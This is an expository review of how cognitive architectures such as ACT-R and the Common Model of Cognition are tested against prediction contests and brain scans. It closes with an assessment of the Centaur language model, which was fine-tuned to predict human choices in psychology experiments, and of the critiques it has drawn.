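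Lebiere and colleagues then looked more closely at the noisy sequence and separated the ability to correct the present error from the ability to anticipate the next inflow. Without the noise, a controller can correct every error in full and still be wrong about every inflow. Suppose the target is 6 gallons and the controller corrects the present error on the assumption that the last inflow will repeat. If the tank holds 10 gallons after an inflow of 5, the controller removes 9, but only 1 arrives and the level falls to 2. The controller then adds 3, but 5 arrive and the level returns to 10.

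Most people's corrections correlated with the present error at 0.45 to 0.85, and their anticipation of the inflow scored 0 to 0.4. Reitter's winning model scored above 0.9 for correction but strongly negative for anticipation, so it was consistently one step behind, like the controller in the example. The model by Iglesias and colleagues came closest to the average person, with about 0.7 and 0.1, but it behaved identically on every run, whereas people varied a great deal. Marc Halbrügge's model varied more and came closest to how people changed with practice. Each of the three finalists was therefore the best by some reasonable standard, and the organisers concluded that it was hard to name a best model in general.

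### Architecture or modeller

Even when modelers have not seen the data, a prediction tests the architecture together with the knowledge they added for the task. Gluck (2008), in *Barriers, Bridges, and Progress in Cognitive Modeling for Military Applications*, lists the need to supply new knowledge for each domain among the field's main obstacles.

*Modeling with Perceptual and Memory Constraints* (Rosbe, Chong and Kieras, 2001), a report on the EPIC-Soar entry in AMBR's first round, gives an idea of how much the modellers contribute. Rosbe, Chong and Kieras modelled the controller's eye movements and forgetting in detail. They acknowledge that a modeller working at this level will sometimes find no data or established theory to draw on, and may have to rely on introspection, intuition or a best guess. They also predicted that mouse movements would contribute very little to differences in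 performance, because people carry out a familiar series of clicks at about the same speed whatever else is going on. They later learned that they were right, as the time people took over these actions did not differ significantly between conditions. But the prediction came from thinking about the task, and someone using another architecture could have made it just as easily.

When only one team uses each architecture, a win could be due to either the architecture or the team's talent. In the water-tank challenge, the winning entry and at least one that missed the top three both used ACT-R, so the choice of architecture can't explain the difference between Reitter's model and Peebles and Banks's. A better contest would have several teams use each architecture, or have one team build the same strategy in several architectures. It would also give more credit to compliant models, whose behavior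 comes more from the architecture than from added rules.

### Tournaments of choice

Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth ran contests on a much simpler task, which leaves modellers less knowledge to add. People chose between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. The organisers published the results for 60 such problems and how well their own baseline models performed, then asked entrants to predict how often people would take the gamble in 60 new problems drawn from the same distribution. They held separate competitions for gambles people read about, gambles they could sample before making one choice, and gambles they faced repeatedly, learning from the outcomes.

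Terrence Stewart, Robert West and Christian Lebiere won the competition on repeated choices with a model built in ACT-R. A version of prospect theory, the standard psychological account of risky choice, won the competition in which people read about the gambles, and a mixture of several decision rules won the third, in which people sampled the gambles before choosing.

The most successful models of choices from experience all assumed that people rely on a small number of past outcomes. Suppose a gamble wins 1 dollar nine times in ten and loses 10 dollars otherwise, for an average loss of 10 cents. Someone who keeps a running average of all past outcomes will eventually learn to refuse it. Someone who recalls five random outcomes will find no loss among them 59 per cent of the time, and will then accept. ACT-R produces something similar because old memories fade and recent ones dominate. But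 a modeller can assume small samples without adopting ACT-R's buffers, production rules or 50-millisecond cycle, so ACT-R's win supports this one idea much more than the whole architecture.

Another competition the same year made this clearer. Groups of players repeatedly decided whether to enter a market that became less profitable as more of them entered. The winning model added a limit on how far back memory reaches to the organisers' best baseline, which already assumed small samples and a tendency to repeat the last choice until something surprising happens. The runner-up used instance-based learning, a theory that uses ACT-R's memory equations to weight each past outcome by how easily it comes to mind. Models that relied on small samples did much better than models that used running averages, so the contest was a good test of assumptions about memory, but a much weaker test of architectures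 because the winner didn't use one.

Cleotilde Gonzalez, Varun Dutt and Tomás Lejarraga had entered two versions of the instance-based model. One used the same three free parameters for all four players in a group, and the other gave each player a separate set, for a total of 12. The 12-parameter version did better in the competition, but the three-parameter version did better when they later tested both on a wider range of new cases. Testing on secret data therefore doesn't always penalise flexibility, especially when the new problems come from the same distribution as the old ones.

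The later contests moved further away from architectures. Erev's group organised another in 2015, with a wider range of gambles and a baseline called BEAST, which combines an estimate of each option's average value with several ways of mentally sampling outcomes. A variant of BEAST won. BEAST-GB, which won the 2018 contest, fed BEAST's prediction and other psychologically motivated quantities into gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Ori Plonsky and colleagues published a full account of BEAST-GB in 2025 and found that it also outperformed neural networks trained on choice data alone in a much larger collection of risky choices. This is good evidence that BEAST's psychological ideas help predict what people will choose. But nobody proposes that people decide by adding up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, and a contest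 that scores only predictions doesn't reward a model for having parts that correspond to anything in the mind.

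## Predicting brain scans from the parts of an architecture

Prediction contests score a model's output, so they can't show whether its parts correspond to anything in a person's head. To test the parts, Anderson's group began in 2003 to assign ACT-R's modules to small brain regions and to use running models to predict how active each region would be while people worked on a task. Each assignment is a bridging assumption. When a prediction fails, either the model of the mind or the assumption about the brain may be wrong, and it is often hard to tell which.

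### From working times to a predicted scan

Functional MRI measures the BOLD response, a change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity by several seconds. To predict it, a modeller runs ACT-R and records when each module is busy. The record is a demand function D(t), which is 1 while the module works and 0 while it is idle. ACT-R modellers assume that each moment of work produces a response that rises and falls according to the formula

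H(t) = m(t/s)ᵃe^(−t/s)

where t is the time since the work, m sets the height of the curve, s stretches it in time and a determines its shape. The peak comes after a × s seconds. For the auditory cortex, Anderson and colleagues used a = 7 and s = 0.63 seconds, which puts the peak at 4.41 seconds. The predicted scan is the sum of the responses to all the work so far, an operation called convolution:

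B(t) = ∫₀ᵗ D(x)H(t − x)dx

Suppose a person clicks a mouse twice, and each click alone would produce a response that peaks at 1. If the clicks are 2 seconds apart, then 5 seconds after the first click, it contributes 0.94 and the second, which is 3 seconds old, contributes 0.63, for a total of about 1.58. The total peaks at 1.68 shortly afterwards and then declines, so the two clicks produce a single hump. If the clicks are 6 seconds apart, they produce two humps with heights of about 1 and a dip to 0.36 between them. The area under the curve is the same in both cases because the manual module has done the same amount of work.

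Imaging is therefore much better at testing how much a module works than when it works. If a retrieval and an update to the problem swapped places in an ACT-R model, their curves would each move by a fraction of a second. A scanner that takes one image every 2 seconds would hardly detect that shift. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they can separate two periods of work in one module only if they are many seconds apart. Modellers also usually adjust m, and often a and s, to fit the scans. When m is fitted, a good fit tests the differences between conditions but not the absolute size of the response.

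### Choosing the regions

Anderson and colleagues assign ACT-R's retrieval module to part of the prefrontal cortex, its imaginal module to part of the parietal cortex, and its goal module to the anterior cingulate cortex. They assign the procedural module, which fires the rules, to the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia deep in the brain. These regions tend to become active together in complex tasks, so the best evidence for the assignments comes from experiments that vary one kind of work while holding the others constant.

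In one memory experiment, people either saw a pair of items or constructed the pair by completing a fragment. The prefrontal region responded equally in both conditions, but the parietal region responded more strongly when people constructed the pair. In other experiments, the researchers made facts harder to retrieve by linking them to more associations or leaving a longer delay. Activity then increased in the prefrontal region but not in the other three regions.

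Other researchers think the prefrontal region selects among memories that people have already retrieved. Anderson and colleagues reply that ACT-R doesn't distinguish selection from retrieval, since a harder selection makes the retrieval last longer. They may be right, but then activity in this region isn't evidence for ACT-R over the rival explanation unless someone can vary selection and retrieval separately.

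### Children learning algebra

The best-known application is a study of children aged 11 to 14 who learned to solve simple equations. After a day of private tutoring, they practised on a computer for an hour a day over five days. The equations took zero steps (1x + 0 = 4), one step, or two steps (7x + 1 = 29) to solve. The researchers scanned the children on the first and last days of practice.

An ACT-R model of the task got faster at about the same rate as the children. By the fifth day, a two-step equation took about as long as a one-step equation had on the first day. The model gets faster because it learns new rules and retrieves arithmetic facts more quickly.

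The model could explain two differences between the regions in the scans. The prefrontal region hardly responded to equations with no steps, which require almost no retrieval. The anterior cingulate responded more to longer equations, but its response hardly changed with practice. In the model, practice speeds up the steps but doesn't change the strategy, so the number of goal changes stays the same.

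Anderson and colleagues report that each of the four modules matched its own region best, regardless of how they set the parameters. There are 24 ways to pair four modules with four regions, so an arbitrary pairing would have come out best about one time in 24. That is respectable evidence, but the scans were published in 2004, a year before the model described here, so the match is a fit rather than a prediction. Most of the curves were also alike, with more activity for harder equations and less after practice.

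Imaging also changed ACT-R. Earlier versions had a single module for goals and for representations of the problem, and Anderson's group split it in two partly because of brain scans. This is a good use of data, but those scans can't also serve as an independent test of the split.

### Three tasks at once

In *The Neural Correlates of Problem States*, Borst, Taatgen and colleagues (2010) ran a stricter test by fixing their predictions before they scanned anyone. They studied the imaginal module, which they call the problem state. It holds one intermediate result, which a model can read instantly but needs 200 milliseconds to replace. The old result goes into long-term memory, and the model may later retrieve the wrong one. Two tasks should therefore interfere badly if both need to keep an intermediate result, but much less if only one does.

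In the experiment, people alternated between subtraction and typing, entering one digit and then one letter until they had entered ten of each. They saw only one column of the subtraction at a time. In the hard version, they had to borrow in six of the ten columns and remember while typing whether they had just borrowed. In the easy typing task, each letter appeared on the screen. In the hard one, a ten-letter word appeared once and then disappeared, so people had to remember the word and their place in it. In half the trials, they also listened to a story and answered a question about it. The model doesn't use its problem state for listening.

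The same model had already fitted response times and errors from an earlier experiment. For the scans, Borst and colleagues kept ACT-R's default values of a = 6 and s = 0.75 and didn't scale the heights of the curves, so they predicted the curves' shapes but not their sizes. Thirteen students took part. One fell asleep in the scanner, another ignored the story and a third had a faulty recording, which left ten.

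The students' behaviour mostly agreed with the model, but the scans gave more mixed results. When both tasks were hard, the students made disproportionately many errors in both and took disproportionately long to type each letter. The corresponding effect on subtraction times was not significant (p = .13), although it had been in earlier experiments.

| Module and region | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
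| Problem state: intraparietal sulcus | No activity when both tasks are easy; a disproportionate increase when both are hard | Some activity even when both were easy; a disproportionate increase with the story (p = .049) but not without it |
| Retrieval: prefrontal cortex | More activity for each hard task; a disproportionate increase when both are hard | More activity for each hard task, except for hard typing with the story; no disproportionate increase |
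| Manual: motor cortex | Lower, broader curves in harder conditions, with the same total activity | As predicted |
| Visual: fusiform gyrus | Lower, broader curves in harder conditions; more total activity for hard subtraction and slightly less for hard typing | As predicted, except that hard typing did not reduce activity |
| Aural: auditory cortex | Activity only with the story, and slightly less when the other tasks are hard | Activity only with the story; no significant reduction |

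The disproportionate increase was the most important prediction, because it would reflect the model's swapping of problem states at every step. Borst and colleagues looked for it in two regions, with and without the story, and found it in one case out of four, with a p-value just below the usual threshold. If the effect didn't exist and the four tests were independent, at least one would still be significant about 19 per cent of the time, though about half of these results would go in the wrong direction. With ten participants, this is weak evidence that the problem state is located in the intraparietal sulcus.

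The motor cortex gave the clearest match but is the least informative about ACT-R, because anyone who knew the response times and the BOLD formula could have predicted its curve without a theory of thought. People made 20 clicks in every condition and spaced them further apart when the tasks were hard. Spreading the same number of clicks over a longer time produces a lower, broader curve, as in the example with two clicks.

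Borst and colleagues offer two explanations for the problem with the parietal region. The region processes visual and spatial information, so it may have responded to the display in every condition and obscured the differences between them. Or people may have stored information in their problem state even when the task didn't require it. The story might have stopped them, which would explain why the predicted effect appeared only with the story. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with a model in which listening doesn't use the problem state.

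Borst and colleagues explain the missing effect in the prefrontal cortex by how short the retrieval may have been. To return to a task, the model retrieves the old problem state and then restores it, but the earlier response times had shown only how long the two steps took together. If the retrieval is very short, because the person stored the information seconds ago and the display gives a reminder, it would hardly affect the scan. They conclude that the missing effect was "not an inevitable prediction" of their theory. This is plausible, but it also means that the failed prediction counts very little against the theory. To their credit, they chose not to change the model after seeing the scans.

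The predictions fit the detailed shape of each curve only modestly. Borst and colleagues used the same response formula throughout the brain, although the real response varies by region, and activity from one trial may have carried over into the next. They argue that neither problem should much affect the comparison of total activity between conditions.

### Revising the mapping after a miss

The parietal prediction had also failed in an earlier version of the experiment, without the story. Borst, Taatgen and colleagues, in *Testing fMRI Predictions of a Dual-Task Interference Model*, had usable data from nine participants. Their model predicted no parietal activity when both tasks were easy and by far the most when both were hard, but the measured curves for the four conditions looked much alike.

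They responded by changing the mapping so that the parietal region also served ACT-R's visual-location module, which represents where things are and had not been mapped to a region before. To estimate the module's contribution, they used another experiment in which people simply pressed a key when something appeared. In those data, multiplying fusiform gyrus activity by 0.57 best predicted parietal activity. When they added visual-location activity to their model with this weight, the model's prediction closely fitted the scans.

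The weight came from separate data, so it was not simply tuned to make the model fit, and Borst and colleagues called the change tentative. In Lakatos's terms, this change to the protective belt would be progressive if it led to a successful new prediction. It does imply a new prediction, that the parietal region should respond when people look at a display even if they have nothing to keep in mind. But the study with the story used the standard mapping, and the model again wrongly predicted no activity in the easy condition. The revised mapping would probably have done better there, but nobody had committed to it in advance.

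Borst and colleagues also moved the memory region to a nearby location where every participant's response was positive, because four of the nine had shown a negative response in the standard one. This is harder to defend, because they chose the new location from the same scans that were supposed to test the prediction. The choice didn't guarantee the predicted order of the conditions, but it made some agreement more likely.

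### An outside test in Oldenburg

Möbus, Lenk and colleagues at the University of Oldenburg, who had not developed the mapping, gave it a less favourable test in *Checking the Brain Mapping Hypothesis*. They scanned 33 children aged 11 to 13 who had learned an artificial language of chemical formulas. The children heard and saw the name of a compound made of invented elements, such as Pekir or Nukem, and chose which of two diagrams matched it. They could check the six rules in any order, whereas earlier studies by Anderson's group had required everyone to use the same strategy.

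Möbus and colleagues built four ACT-R models, each with a different strategy, and used the children's response times to estimate which strategy each child had followed. They did not use the scans for this, because assigning each child the strategy that best fitted the scan would have favoured ACT-R.

In the left hemisphere, the predicted and measured curves correlated at about 0.69 for the aural module and up to 0.65 for the visual module. The correlations were 0.46 to 0.50 for the procedural module, 0.37 to 0.41 for memory retrieval and about 0.25 for the imaginal module. The goal module's correlation was negative, at about −0.26. Each curve had 400 points, so even a correlation of 0.1 was statistically significant. Möbus and colleagues therefore preferred to judge the results by the share of variance explained, which is about 48 per cent for the aural module but only 6 or 7 per cent for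 the imaginal module.

They also compared every module's prediction with every region. The aural module always matched its own region best, and the visual module did so for most strategies, but no other module did. This conflicts with the algebra study, in which all four inner modules matched their own regions best. The successes are also not very specific to ACT-R, because almost any theory would put hearing in the auditory cortex.

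The models may have been wrong. They set a single goal at the start of each trial, which Möbus and colleagues thought was probably a mistake, and they left out what children did during the long pauses. The group planned to refine the models and look for other regions. In a follow-up, *From fMRI Data To Cognitive Models* (2011), they combined the earlier models into one that fitted the scans better. They concluded that the mapping was "not to be dismissed", although its predictions for some modules were still inexact. The better fit is weak evidence because they built the new model after seeing the earlier results.

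### Finding the regions from the data

Choosing brain regions from the literature can let a researcher's preferences influence the choice. To reduce that influence, Borst, Nijboer and colleagues (2015), in *Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition*, defined new regions for five ACT-R modules. They used an analysis of five earlier experiments that had searched the brain for places where activity followed the curve an ACT-R model predicted for each module. Most of the new regions overlapped with the old ones, but the parietal region moved forward and the visual region moved from the fusiform gyrus to the middle occipital gyrus, further back in the brain.

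They then tried both mappings on two other experiments. In the first, people solved puzzles that required repeated addition, such as 4 + 3 + 2. The researchers had modelled similar tasks before and expected a good fit. With either mapping, the model's curves for four modules explained at least two-thirds of the variance in the scans.

In the second, harder experiment, nineteen people followed a moving dot, counted high tones or judged whether each letter matched the one two places earlier, and sometimes did two of these tasks at once. Borst and colleagues took their model from a previous study and didn't adjust it. It reproduced the main patterns in people's errors and response times, though it greatly overestimated their errors in following the dot.

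In this model, both counting and the letter task use the problem state, so doing them together should greatly increase parietal and prefrontal activity. The scans showed no such increase, and the parietal region seemed less active when people combined the tasks. Counting alone hardly activated it. The model explained only 8 per cent of the variance in this region with the new mapping and 1 per cent with the old one. Borst and colleagues suggest that people may have kept count by silently repeating the number.

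This is the strongest case for brain imaging in the ACT-R literature, because the scans showed a problem that the behavioural data had not. The predictions failed under both mappings, so a slightly misplaced module is a less likely explanation. The scans are evidence against the assumption that people store the count in the problem state, but not against ACT-R as a whole, because a modeller could build another ACT-R model that counts by silent rehearsal.

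Borst and colleagues used a trusted model to check the mapping in their first experiment, then used the mapping to check a model in the second. Both approaches are reasonable if whichever one they rely on, the model or the mapping, has independent support. They warn that researchers must never use a mapping to test the model it was created from. The mapping is also unfinished. The old visual region responded mainly to letters and the new one to the moving dot, and Borst and colleagues suggest that ACT-R needs another module for spatial vision. *How to Match Cognitive Model Predictions With EEG Data* (Preuss, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) still describes finding the brain areas that correspond to a model's simulated activity as an unsolved problem, particularly for electrical recordings from the scalp.

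### Regions with more than one job

These studies assume that a region is active whenever its module is, but that other processes may activate it too. Missing activity is therefore evidence against a model, but researchers can easily attribute unexpected activity to those other processes.

Suppose a region is active in 90 per cent of tasks that use a certain module and 60 per cent of tasks that don't. Activity there raises the odds that people used the module by a factor of only 1.5, while inactivity lowers them by a factor of four.

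ACT-R's modellers can reply that they predict how activity changes across conditions and over time, not just whether it occurs. A region's other functions would produce the same pattern only if they varied in the same way. This is a good reply for the experiment with constructed pairs, where only one kind of work changed. It is less convincing for most of the algebra results, because looking, retrieval, the number of steps and effort all increase with the length of the equation.

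The caudate nucleus is the most difficult case. In simple tasks, the number of production rules a model fires predicts caudate activity well, but the other regions follow much the same pattern. In more complex tasks, the caudate shows bursts of activity at task boundaries, which Anderson and colleagues could not predict from the number of rules. They had some success using the amount of information that the rules pass on instead. They also acknowledge that researchers more often link this region to learning from rewards. A modeller can therefore change how a module's work is measured as well as which brain region it is matched to, and each change needs a further experiment before it counts as evidence for the theory.

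### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom published an outline that they thought several architectures had come to share, including ACT-R, Soar and Rosenbloom's newer system, Sigma. They called it the Standard Model of the Mind, and researchers later renamed it the Common Model of Cognition. It has five components (perception, action, working memory, long-term memory and procedural memory) and specifies which of them exchange information directly.

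The ACT-R studies tested how hard each module works. Tests of the Common Model are about the connections between components. Stocco, Laird and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Evidence from Neuroimaging Data for a Standard Model of the Mind*, ran an early one using dynamic causal modelling, a statistical method for comparing possible wirings of the brain. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

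dy/dt = Ay + Cx

where y is the activity of the regions and x represents events in the experiment, such as pictures appearing. The numbers in C determine how strongly each event affects each region, and those in A determine how strongly the regions affect one another. A proposed wiring specifies which connections in A may exist. The method adjusts their strengths, converts the simulated activity into a BOLD response, compares it with the scan, and penalises wirings that are more complex.

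Stocco and colleagues assigned perception to the visual cortex, action to the motor cortex, working memory to the prefrontal cortex, long-term memory to the hippocampus and surrounding tissue, and procedural memory to the basal ganglia. They analysed four data sets with 24 to 28 people each. The tasks ranged from reporting the direction of an arrow to solving pattern puzzles from an intelligence test.

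The tested version of the Common Model let procedural memory regulate the signals that other regions send to working memory. In one rival model, procedural memory affected working memory directly, and in the other, every region was connected to every other. The Common Model outperformed both on all four data sets, with a probability of at least 0.99 in each comparison. The result against the fully connected model suggests that adding connections doesn't automatically improve the score.

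A larger test, again led by Andrea Stocco, followed in 2021. It used brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI* reports that the scans came from 200 people. *The Structured Mind at Rest* (Sibert, Hake and Stocco, 2022) reports that the test covered seven kinds of thinking, including language, mathematics, decision-making and social inference, recorded in six tasks.

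This time the Common Model had six rivals. In three of them, a single hub (the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe) exchanged signals with all the other regions, which had no direct connections to one another. In the other three, signals passed through a hierarchy from perception to action, with the basal ganglia at different points along the way. The Common Model again fitted better than all its rivals.

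Sibert and colleagues then applied the same comparison to 168 people resting in the scanner with their eyes open. There were no task events to use as inputs, so they simulated background activity with slow waves at four frequencies. They calculated that the data again favoured the Common Model over each rival, by a factor of more than 10²⁵⁰.

That number is less impressive than it looks because it comes from multiplying the evidence from 168 people, and an average factor of about 31 per person would be enough to produce it. The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same wiring. When Sibert and colleagues allowed the best wiring to differ between people, they found a 96.4 per cent probability that the Common Model was the most widespread of the seven. Its connection strengths at rest also correlated at 0.83 with those during tasks, about as closely as the strengths for different tasks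 correlated with one another. Sibert and colleagues conclude that a single structure supports both rest and tasks. But since the Common Model did best even when people had no task, its wiring may reflect the brain's stable connections more than the steps of thought.

### Beating six rivals

Five regions have 20 possible one-way connections between them, each of which could be present or absent, so there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, possible wirings. The Common Model outperformed six of them, which makes it the best of the seven tested. Sibert and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their five components leave out large parts of the brain. They describe the Common Model as broadly a prefrontal hub with an added connection from perception to action, so outperforming the prefrontal-hub alternative supports that added connection more than the model as a whole.

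One reply is to infer the connections from the scans without choosing the rivals first. Sibert and colleagues report that Holly Hake and others did this by looking for regions whose activity helps predict later activity in other regions. The network they found was more similar to the Common Model than to the other wirings they compared. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on weak rivals, but the study still used regions chosen to match the Common Model's components.

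Steffen and Sibert found a more serious problem in *Less Than the Sum of its Parts*, when they checked how well the Common Model predicted each region. On scans of 100 people doing a social task, the Common Model again beat the same six rivals overall. They also compared its predictions for each region with a flat line at that region's average activity. The model did significantly better than the flat line in perception for 94 people, in working memory for 54 and in action for 45, but in procedural memory for nine and in long-term memory for five. It beat the flat line in all five regions for two people, and in none for four.

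Averaged over the five regions, the Common Model beat the flat line for 41 people, and the rivals did about equally well, each beating it for between 39 and 42. Dynamic causal modelling doesn't require a close fit in every region. But if the predicted activity for a region fits no better than a flat line, the data contain little information about when that region responds to the others, and so about its connections. This is a particular problem for the two long-term memory systems, which are central to both ACT-R and Soar.

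Steffen and Sibert don't recommend removing the poorly fitted regions. The basal ganglia are small, deep and difficult to scan, and a region may take part in a task without changing its activity between conditions. These are good reasons not to reject the Common Model because of the poor fits, but also not to treat its overall win as confirming every connection.

Soar does not appear to have had an imaging test like ACT-R's. Its supporters can claim some indirect support from the analyses of the Common Model, because Soar shares that model's outline. But those analyses include no operators, impasses or chunking, and none of the predicted activity came from a running Soar program. They also cannot support Soar over ACT-R, because both fit the outline.

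### Thinking with damaged basal ganglia

Brain damage also tests the mapping. The mapping puts the system that fires ACT-R's production rules in the basal ganglia, so severe damage there should almost stop thought. Parkinson's disease deprives the basal ganglia of dopamine, and surgeons sometimes destroy small parts of them to relieve its symptoms. Patients may think more slowly and find it hard to start an action or switch between tasks, but most can still talk, remember and reason.

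Defenders of the mapping can point out that the damage is rarely complete. If some of the system still works, ACT-R might predict slower and less reliable thought, which is roughly what many patients experience. Anderson and colleagues also accept that cortical regions communicate by routes other than the basal ganglia, and they list how to include these direct connections in ACT-R as an unsolved problem. Adding them could explain why patients can still think, but it would weaken the claim that production rules coordinate all the modules.

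In the Common Model comparisons, one of the losing wirings sent all communication through the basal ganglia, an arrangement Sibert and colleagues attribute to Anderson. That it lost suggests that other routes matter, although they caution that the rivals are not exact versions of any architecture. The basal ganglia were also among the regions that Steffen and Sibert found hardest to predict. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity* applied the Common Model to people with Parkinson's disease and found that the basal ganglia had a greater influence on other connections. That could mean that the surviving tissue compensates for the damage, or that the disease disrupts the signals that tissue sends. To test ACT-R this way, modellers would have to simulate the damage first and predict both the change in the scan and the mistakes patients make.

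## Centaur: a language model trained to predict human choices

Centaur is a large language model trained to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. It involves no testable claims like the one ACT-R's modellers make about what the basal ganglia do. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and their collaborators released a preprint about Centaur in 2024 and published the work in *Nature* in July 2025. They presented it as a step towards the unified theory that Newell had called for. Centaur predicted people's choices better than specialised models in nearly every experiment they tried, but critics doubt that it explains any of those choices.

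### Ten million choices written out as text

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, already trained to predict the next word in ordinary text. The team then compiled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments cover gambling, memory, category learning and planning, among other things. The team rewrote each experiment by hand as text, so that a transcript of one person's session includes the instructions, what appeared on each trial, which key the person pressed and what happened next.

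Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on a specialised collection, so that it gave a higher probability to the keys people had pressed. They left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained added ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. That is still about 105 million, or ten for every choice in Psych-101. A model with so many trainable parameters could memorise a good deal of its training data, so its fit to that data means little. The team therefore trained it on 90 per cent of the people in each experiment and tested it on the rest.

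### Scores on new people and new tasks

The score is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, averaged over all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better. A model that gives the key the person pressed a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22 on that trial, and one that gives it 0.1 scores 2.30. Giving every key the same probability scores 0.69 with two keys and 1.10 with three.

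| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments (average) | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models, which included prospect theory and several models of learning from reward. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which the team had one.

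The comparison on new people put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model a single set of parameters for everyone, but researchers normally fit such models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur's input includes the whole session so far, so it can pick up a person's habits as it goes.

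For the new cover story, the team used the two-step task. In the spaceship version, a player chooses one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other, and then looks for treasure where it lands. Psych-101 contains this version but not one with magic carpets. Centaur still predicted choices in the carpet version well, which shows that it had learned more than the wording of the original story.

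Centaur's lead was widest on the three-option task, mostly because the specialised model did so badly. That model's parameters came from a two-option task, and its score of 0.98 is only slightly better than guessing. Psych-101 has no three-option tasks of this kind, but has some with more than three options. In logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately kept out of the training data, Centaur improved on Llama but gave people's actual answers a typical probability of only 19 per cent. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six other new experiments, including moral decisions and economic games, and report that it captured people's behaviour in all of them.

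Centaur doesn't produce response times, so the team predicted them using Hick's law, according to which people respond more slowly when a choice is more uncertain. They measured how evenly Centaur's probabilities were spread over the options and fitted a regression that used this measure to predict nearly four million response times. The regression accounted for 58 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 per cent using Llama's probabilities and 38 per cent using the specialised models'. Centaur's probabilities evidently reflect which choices are uncertain for people, but the connection between uncertainty and time came from Hick's law. In ACT-R, by contrast, the mechanism that retrieves a fact also determines how long the retrieval takes.

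The team has released a smaller version, Minitaur, which does about as well on experiments close to its training data but generalises less robustly. They are inviting contributions to a successor collection, Psych-201, and want to include people's ages and personality traits so a future model can capture differences between individuals.

### Alignment with brain scans

Binz and colleagues also report that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal activity more like the brain's. They used scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, none of whom saw the spaceship story. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression on two blocks of trials to predict the scan from Centaur's internal activity, then tested it on a third block. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did at every layer they examined, and much better than the quantities in a traditional cognitive model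 did.

The comparison with Llama is the more informative of the two. The regression has far more numbers to combine from a large network than from a small cognitive model, so it is more likely to find a combination that follows a region's activity. Llama is the same size as Centaur, so the difference between them must come from the fine-tuning.

A second test used scans of five people reading sentences. Fine-tuning raised the correlation by an average of 0.007 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), which Binz and colleagues call marginal. The gain was not significant in any single layer.

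Neither test resembles the ones that ACT-R's modellers ran. Borst and Taatgen's group predicted activity in the parietal cortex by saying beforehand which module worked there and when, so the scan could show that they were wrong. A regression fits the mapping between network and brain from the data, so nobody has to say what any part of the network does. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) add that a network and a brain may show similar patterns simply because both are responding to the same task. They found that models without Centaur's fine-tuning could also reach high alignment. Other language models also came close to Centaur's fit to behaviour on the two-step task when the researchers simply gave them information about how the task works.

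### Predicting choices without the task

In a long experiment, much of people's behaviour can be predicted from what they have just done. If someone repeats the previous choice on 80 per cent of trials, a model that uses only this pattern scores 0.50, well below the 0.69 for guessing, even though it has no information about the task. Centaur could have gained part of its lead in this way.

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested this by separating the task description from the record of past choices. They found that Centaur beat the specialised models even without a task description, and that on some other tasks it did worse than those models without the past choices. They concluded that much of its advantage came from regularities in the order of people's choices.

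Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a related test on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. In one condition they deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial. In another they kept only the sequence of keys. In a third they replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, regardless of the rest of the text. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when only the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when it had just the keys.

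Some of these results are more damaging than others. The trial descriptions contain a lot of information about the task, such as how many points the person would have won by planting a tree, so a good model should be able to predict choices without the instructions. The order to choose J is a strange test of a predictor, because if the transcript shows a person pressing other keys trial after trial, it is sensible to predict that they will keep ignoring the order. The condition with only the keys is harder to explain away, because it shows that Centaur can outperform a theory of a task without any information about the task. That result counts as much against the specialised models, which make little use of people's habits, as against Centaur.

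Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of their conditions, so it does use the task information. They concluded that it doesn't truly understand instructions, but not that the general approach is invalid. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute similarly said that four tasks do not refute the programme but do shift the burden of proof. Live Science asked the Centaur team about the findings but had received no response by publication.

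### Letting the model choose

In all of these tests, Centaur predicts one choice at a time and then receives the person's real choice before predicting the next, so a wrong prediction is not carried forward. A harder test is to let the model make its own choices, give it the feedback those choices produce, and see whether the whole session looks human.

Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with a game in which one option pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the two swap after 50 trials. People notice within several trials and switch. A model that usually repeats the player's last choice predicts the player quite well, because it is wrong mainly around the switch. But when the model plays by itself, nothing prompts it to switch.

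Centaur showed some of this weakness when it made its own choices in the task. It predicted choices better than Llama did, but its own behaviour changed less after the swap than Llama's. In some runs it chose the first option on every trial to the end. The choices it had to predict here came from a standard model of reward learning, not from people, but both that model and people change their choices after the swap.

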